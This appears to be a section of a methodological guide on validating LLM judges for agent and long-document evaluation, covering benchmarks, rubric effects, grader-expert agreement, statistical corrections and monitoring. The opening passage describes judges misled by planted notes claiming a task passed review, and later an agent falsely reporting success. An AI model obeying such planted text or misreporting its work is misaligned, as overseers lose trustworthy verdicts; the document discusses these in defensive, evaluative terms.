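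A judge with access to the agent's environment can also change it. If the judge saves a file, for example, it may repair or destroy the evidence. It may also read text planted to influence it, such as a note in a file saying that the task has passed review. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a judge that has read-only tools and is warned that the text it retrieves may be manipulative. The software blocks whatever the judge isn't supposed to see, so the restriction doesn't depend on the judge following instructions. In *WeaveBench* (2026), the judge starts afresh for every case so that mistakes in one don't carry over to the next. A co-author also spot-checked its verdicts.

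To test for these faults directly, a validation team can plant misleading notes in some failed runs, make a tool return an error in others, and compare the environment before and after judging. The team should also run the same judge model without tools on the same cases, because the tools may add cost without making the verdicts more accurate.

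## Testing judges of long reports and professional documents

Much of the work that companies give to agents ends in a document, such as a market study, a tax memo or a slide deck. A judge has more to check in a long document than in a short answer. Revenue growth may be 12% in the summary but 8% in a table thirty pages later, and both pages look fine when read alone. A report with 20 sections has 190 pairs that could contradict each other. The judge also has to identify sub-topics that the report skips or covers too thinly, and check whether the sources, often dozens of them, support the report's claims.

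Layout matters too, but a judge that reads only extracted text can't see it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of paid professional work, over half of the PDFs GPT-5 made contained stray black squares until the team changed the model's instructions. A judge given only images of the pages can see the layout but not the formulas in a spreadsheet.

### LongJudgeBench

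Chen, Dong and colleagues tested eight judge set-ups on LongJudgeBench, whose outputs average about 9,250 tokens. They ran each set-up with no aid, with a rubric, with a reference (such as an expert's report or a correct answer), and with both a rubric and a reference. The table gives averages over the eight set-ups, calculated from the published results, for every dataset except the creative-writing pairs. The VerifyBench figures show the share of answers the judge correctly marked right or wrong, and the other figures show the share of document pairs the judge put in the same order as people did.

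| Dataset | What people judged | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Overall quality of 200 Chinese research reports | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| RealDeepResearch | Structure, presentation and bias in 640 reports kept as Word files | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| SurGE, structure | Organisation of 164 surveys of computer science research | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
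| SurGE, content | Accuracy, coverage and depth of the same surveys | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| VerifyBench | Whether 316 long worked answers are correct | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| MA | Which of two clinical systematic reviews is more insightful | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

Chen, Dong and colleagues conclude that references help most on average. Most of that gain comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the answer key. Without VerifyBench, a reference raises the average by about 2 points and a rubric by about 3.

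A rubric can help a judge on one task and hurt it on another. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement from 47% to 71% on DeepResearch Bench and from 42% to 72% on the structure of the surveys, but lowered it from 33% to 20% on the surveys' content. Providing a reference along with the rubric cut its agreement on structure from 72% to 15%.

The rubric worked best on DeepResearch Bench, where every judge scored between 69% and 72% with it, including GPT-4o mini, which had scored 38% without it. The experts who scored these reports agreed with one another about 68% of the time, so the judges may not be able to improve much further.

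The low figures for RealDeepResearch understate how well the judges agreed with people. Judges scored each report separately, and a tie between two scores counted as an error unless people had also tied. Without aids, GPT-4o mini agreed with people on only 35% of pairs, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with theirs. Refusals also counted as errors, and some judges refused to score reports about criminal law.

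On the clinical reviews, the 32 combinations of judge and setting scored between 39% and 60%, where chance is about 50%. With only 90 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so few of these results differ clearly from chance. The true uncertainty is larger because the dataset compares the same three pairs of review-writing systems 30 times each, and a judge that favors one system's style could gain or lose on a third of the test at once. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology provided the labels. Without a figure for how often they agreed, it is hard to tell whether the judges evaluate medical writing poorly or the students disagreed with each other. Regardless of the labels, GPT-5.2 was inconsistent, changing its choice in 56% of pairs when the order of the two reviews was reversed.

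Length alone doesn't predict how well a judge will do. Chen, Dong and colleagues sorted each dataset by length and found that the agreement of four strong judges generally fell as documents got longer on RealDeepResearch, the surveys and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, agreement peaked in the second-shortest quarter of documents, and on the clinical reviews it showed no clear pattern.

### Why a rubric can hurt

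The rubric lowered agreement for all eight judge set-ups on both survey content and clinical insight. These tasks depend on depth, which is hard to capture in a list of criteria.

One likely cause is that a judge with a list checks whether a topic appears and gives too little weight to what the document says about it. Judges are prone to this even without a list. In one of the benchmark's cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report had about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software syntax and general methods, and only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. A rubric that rewards coverage would make this mistake more likely.

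A rubric can also omit qualities that a document needs to be acceptable. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried a rubric for each of their freelance projects and found that work could meet the criteria but still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They instead had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

Neither explanation fits GPT-5.2's 20% on survey content well. Each topic has one survey by human authors, two long ones by software and a short baseline of about 2,000 tokens. If the experts put the human survey first and the baseline last, a judge that ranked the surveys by length would get at least half of the pairs right. To score 20%, GPT-5.2 must have come close to reversing the experts' order, and its rank correlation with them was −0.34. It may have ranked surveys lower for qualities the experts valued.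 But the experts used 1 for the best survey and 4 for the worst, so a mix-up about the direction of the scale could have the same effect. A team that gets a score far below chance should read some of the judge's raw answers before drawing conclusions about how it judges quality.

Adding a rubric or a reference also makes prompts longer. The four surveys on a topic already total about 115,000 tokens, and prompts that exceeded a model's limit counted as errors. This may partly explain why judges did worse on survey structure with both aids than with either alone.

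*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of adding examples and context to a rubric depends on the subject and the judge. Rubrics have also had mixed results in law and medicine, so a team should test its judge on its own documents, with and without the rubric.

### Checklists from experts

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, designed a method that checks what a document says on each point, and not only whether it mentions the point. Their benchmark has 1,050 examples of 11 tasks, such as summarising a court case or writing a clinical note, each with a reference that in most cases a person wrote. The method, called CLEAR, works in four steps:

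1. Experts write or approve a list of what the document must contain. For a case summary, this includes the legal claim, the law it rests on and the remedy sought.
2. An LLM goes through the document and extracts what it says on each item, or "N/A" if it says nothing. An LLM does the same for the reference.
3. GPT-4o compares the two extracts for each item and decides whether each contains the content of the other.
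4. Recall is the share of items on which the document contains what the reference says, and precision is the share on which the reference contains what the document says. F1 combines the two.

The third step is needed because a judge that checked only whether items were present would have passed a lot of wrong content. Models produced some content for over 67% of the required items, but the best of the 11 models had an average F1 of only 26.8%.

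The method drops anything that doesn't belong to an item on the list, so an invented fact in another paragraph doesn't lower the score. The outputs are also shorter than the benchmark's name suggests. References average more than 5,000 tokens for one legal task and about 1,800 for another, but fewer than 500 for the other nine.

There is little evidence that the automatic check matches expert judgment. Human and automated reviews found that the extracts from the references were more than 90% faithful and complete for case summaries and clinical notes, which supports the second step for those two tasks. For the third step, Ruan and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. Agreement between two models doesn't show that a lawyer or doctor would reach the same verdicts.

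### Graders of paid professional work

GDPval directly compares its automatic grader with experts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, along with their own finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. The automatic grader, built on GPT-5, made the same comparisons and agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

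The 5-point gap makes the grader look better than it is. A verdict earned half credit when only one side declared a tie, so random guessing would score 50%. The experts usually preferred the human's work. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 won 39%, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied only 47.6%. A grader that always chose the human's work would probably have agreed with the experts about two-thirds of the time, as often as the automatic grader did. The automatic grader also did worse when judging work by strong OpenAI models, which are related to it.

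OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading because of limits in the grader's tools rather than its judgment. The grader had no internet access, so it couldn't check work such as finding music online. It could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks, and it had trouble with sounds other than speech and with some fonts. Even for the remaining 208 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

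Mazeika and colleagues went further and had people do all the grading for their benchmark, whose projects include architecture, animation and game design, because they thought automatic systems couldn't yet handle so many file types. They report agreement above 94% between evaluators, but the best agent of late 2025 succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the reported agreement is weak evidence of how reliable the human verdicts are.

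As with BriefMe, experts may approve of a grade they wouldn't have given. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts graded answers to business cases using their own rubrics. Their scores were within ten percentage points of the automatic scores in 40% of cases, while pairs of experts were that close to each other in 46.7%. Yet when the experts reviewed the automatic grading, they rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable.

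A newer benchmark, *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher agreement between its grader and experts. Its 200 tasks include blueprints, scans, maps and other visual files, and experts wrote an average of 71 criteria for each task. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, works as an agent that looks at the rendered pages and runs code to inspect formulas. In a study of 50 documents, it agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%.

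The result probably differs from GDPval's mainly because the graders had a different question to answer. GDPval's experts decided which of two pieces of work was better, while MKA's criteria state the expected value or feature, so experts had already made the hard judgments when they wrote the criteria. The 96.2% figure doesn't show that a client would accept the document. The study also left out low-weight criteria, many of which concern formatting.

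Small error rates add up over a long list of criteria. The grader wrongly passed 7.1% of the criteria that experts had failed, for example by crediting a correct figure that appeared in a document whose final answer was different. It wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that experts had passed. If errors of this second kind were independent, a flawless document graded on 71 criteria would pass all of them only about 22% of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore report the weighted share of criteria met, not the share of perfect documents.

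### What the labels need

People who label professional documents need the source files. In MKA's study, the experts had them and the grader didn't, which worked because the criteria already contained the answers. Without such criteria, anyone who lacks the files can't tell whether a figure in a report matches the ledger it came from. In GDPWorks, a set of 83 further occupational tasks introduced in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), the median task comes with six files, compared with one in GDPval.

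They also need to know what the client wants the document for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, describes a client, Anna, who asked whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date met the residence rule for excluding up to $250,000 of gains from tax. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter a lot if the sale fell through. A labeller who checked only whether the agent had answered her question correctly would have passed the answer.

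Some errors should disqualify a document however good the rest is, but an average over many criteria hides them. In MKA, failing one criterion with the highest weight lowers the score on a typical task by less than 3 points. GDPval's win rates have a similar weakness, since a slightly weaker memo and a dangerous one both count as one loss. When experts sorted GPT-5's losses by severity, they called about 3% catastrophic, a class that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A team should therefore agree on a list of disqualifying errors before labelling starts, record them separately, and measure how many the judge catches. For reports, the list could include a summary that contradicts the body and a source that doesn't support a central claim. LongJudgeBench has no separate label for either error, and RealDeepResearch's annotators didn't check facts exhaustively, so the team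 would have to plant such errors in sound reports.

One expert review per document isn't enough. In GDPval, when other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's work, they preferred GPT-5's in about 23% of ratings. Second and third reviews are expensive, though. A first review of a GDPval task took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86 at median wages. At that rate, having three experts review each of 100 documents would take about 545 hours and cost about $26,000.

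## Reporting results from a judge that makes mistakes

A judge that has passed a validation study still makes mistakes, and they usually don't cancel out in the success rates it produces. Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that marks runs as successes or failures. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it accepts, and specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. The accepted runs are a mixture of real successes and false passes:

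observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

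Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75. An agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time appears to succeed 0.90 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 44.5% of the time. One that succeeds 50% of the time appears to succeed 57.5% of the time, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 13. The correction recovers the first agent's true rate, (0.445 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.30. This judge overstates success rates below about 71% and understates higher ones, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 83.5% of the time.

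Judging more runs doesn't help. With 2,000 runs, the usual 95% interval for the first agent would be 42% to 47%, which is narrow but still well above 30%.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell successes from failures. Dividing by J magnifies errors in the numerator. When J is 0.65, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.5 points in the corrected rate, and when J is 0.2, it becomes five points.

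### When the judge errs more on one system

The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every system it grades. Suppose the judge favours the weaker agent, perhaps because the judge and that agent use the same model, and rejects only 50% of that agent's failures instead of 75%. The weaker agent then appears to succeed 62% of the time, ahead of the stronger one at 57.5%. Correcting both scores with the original specificity of 75% gives 57% for the weaker agent and 50% for the stronger one, so the weaker agent's false lead grows from 4.5 points to about 7.

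*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large was the judge. Applying the same correction to both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen, so unequal errors don't always favour the judge's own model family.

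Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with a confidence interval for that difference. Even when the difference in J is small, a shared correction can mislead. On maths questions, where the two models were almost tied and the difference in J could have been zero, the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

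High overall agreement doesn't rule out this problem. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the true labels 90% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate a system's true rate by 10 points. It could therefore rank two systems in the wrong order unless their true rates differ by more than 20 points.

They also prove that a weak judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades two-option questions against its own answers, and every model it grades correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Any further question a model gets right is one the judge got wrong, so the judge marks the model's answer as wrong, and better models receive lower scores.

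### Combining human labels with judge scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge scores all of them:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose the judge accepts 44.5% of 1,800 unlabelled runs. On another 200 runs, it accepts 46% and people accept 31%. PPI subtracts this 15-point difference from 44.5% and estimates a success rate of 29.5%.

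A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs − judge's average on the labelled ones)

The weight λ (lambda) is close to 0 for a useless judge and close to 1 for an excellent one when most outputs are unlabelled. Here it is about 0.5, so the estimate is 31% + 0.5 × (44.5% − 46%) = 30.25%.

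The table compares the methods for the agent with a true rate of 30%, using 2,000 runs of which people have labelled 200. The margins come from the standard variance formulas for each method.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 44.5% | 2.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 30% | 6.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 30% | 9.2 points |
| PPI | 30% | 6.4 points |
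| PPI++ | 30% | 5.2 points |

With this judge, correcting for sensitivity and specificity is less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than that correction in large samples. But Lee and colleagues point out that the older correction still works when the labelled set and the outputs under test contain different shares of failures, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A team that has deliberately collected extra failures can therefore use them to estimate specificity, whereas ordinary PPI needs a random sample.

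A study that labels some kinds of output more often than others can use Kim's estimator, which adjusts for each output's known chance of being selected. Leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose the next comparison need another adjustment, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from both the human sample and the judge's scores. The human sample adds more uncertainty here. If the judge scored a million runs instead of 2,000, the margin for PPI++ would fall only from 5.2 to 5.1 points. Neither interval accounts for mistakes in the human labels.

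Researchers often skip the correction because their judge agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* shows why this is risky, using 860 student essays on four topics. A panel of six LLMs had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, but its scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while trained raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel had mainly overrated one topic, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. After correction using PPI and 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

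In the same paper's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was very high (0.80 to 0.90), probably because even a small bias looks like a real difference when a judge has little random error.

### How much labelling a judge can save

The saving from PPI++ depends on the correlation, r, between the judge's verdicts and people's. If people label n of N outputs, the result is about as precise as this many human labels would be without a judge:

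effective labels = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

In the agent example, r² is 0.36, so 200 labels with the judge are worth about 296 without it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests using a judge only if r² is at least 0.4. At that threshold, each label is worth about 1.5 when there are many more judge scores than labels. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The paper also advises collecting at least 30 labels for each system compared.

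A judge's agreement rate can be a poor guide to how much it reduces the need for human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences between chatbot answers, but the correlation was only 0.18. By the formula, combining 1,000 human labels with the judge's labels would give at most the precision of about 1,034 human labels.

Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for pass-or-fail scores. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A judge therefore saves the fewest labels when it grades the newest models.

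### When failures are rare

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes a monitor at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. The monitor has 21 LLM judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as making factual errors or mishandling a student in crisis. Analysts review the flags to decide whether to change the product, while a separate system handles moderation in real time.

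On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. After the team changed the judges, they raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct. The 21 judges returned about 52,000 verdicts on these cases, so the 43 failures amount to about one in 1,200 verdicts. When failures are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as with agents' side effects. Wrongly flagging 1% of good responses would produce about 12 false alarms for each real failure.

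The team chose the best model for each judge and rewrote many of the rubrics to ignore doubtful or minor faults. It also ran many of the judges three to five times on each case and raised a flag only if every run failed the response. The judge that checks for shallow answers flagged 55% of cases before these changes and 0.12% afterwards.

The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. The team chose the settings on the same cases it reported results for, and it audited the flags differently before and after. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for responses that were cut off or malformed, which a program could often detect. Without those, 13 of 58 flags were correct, or 22%.

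To check that the stricter rule didn't hide serious failures, the team tested the judges on 570 such failures, and the judges caught them all. These cases were also synthetic, and the team designed each one to be unmistakable and discarded borderline ones, so the test doesn't show how many subtler failures the judges miss in real use. Requiring unanimity could hide many of those. If the runs were independent, a judge that catches a borderline failure 80% of the time would catch it in all five runs only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be unsuitable for real-time moderation.

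### What the judge may decide

An LLM judge can be used without human review when its mistakes do little harm or when a correction can remove their average effect. For example, it can compare two versions of a system over many outputs, or send weak drafts back for another attempt. It can also choose which outputs people should read first, though a simpler tool may do this better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared a small statistical model with an LLM judge at detecting runs in which agents wrongly reported success. When each flagged 10% of runs, the small model caught 72% of the false reports and the judge caught 13%. Half of the small model's flags were wrong, so a person had to check them.

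The judge should pass an output to a person in these cases:

- A false pass could cause serious or irreversible harm, as with advice in a medical emergency or a large payment. Even fairly good judges of agents accept roughly one failed run in seven.
- The verdict changes when the judge runs again or sees two answers in the opposite order.
- A program or database contradicts the judge.
- The output is of a kind that the validation study barely covered.

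People should also read a random sample of the outputs that the judge accepted, because reviewing only the outputs it flagged can't show what it missed. If they check 300 accepted outputs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate among accepted outputs is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 and find no failures. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, also recommends periodic human review.

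### When to validate again

A change in the judge can look like a change in the product. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the share of responses passing its factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses hadn't become less accurate. A team should keep the judge on the same model version where it can, and test any replacement before using its scores.

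A validation result may also stop applying when the system under test changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises this question for judges trained on older models' answers, and it applies equally to a judge tuned on experts' scores.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, version or prompt | Run the new judge on the existing labelled outputs. Collect new labels if the team used the old ones to improve the prompt. |
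| The system under test | Label a random sample of its outputs and measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again. |
| The language | Have fluent speakers with the necessary expertise label outputs in that language. |
| The task or the rubric | Run a new validation study. |
| Nothing known | Label a small random sample at regular intervals. |

Changing the judge is the cheapest of these because the human labels remain valid.

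### What to disclose

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about its draft guidance, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. Until they do, a report that relies on an LLM judge should state:

- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, and any changes during the study
- who labelled the outputs, how the team chose the labellers and the outputs, and how often the labellers agreed
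- whether the team used any of the labelled outputs to improve the judge
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system and language, with confidence intervals and the counts behind them
- the raw result, the corrected result, the method of correction, and what the confidence interval includes
- for a monitor, how many flags it raised, how many were right, and how many unflagged outputs people checked
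- which test cases were synthetic
- which decisions the judge made alone and which went to a person
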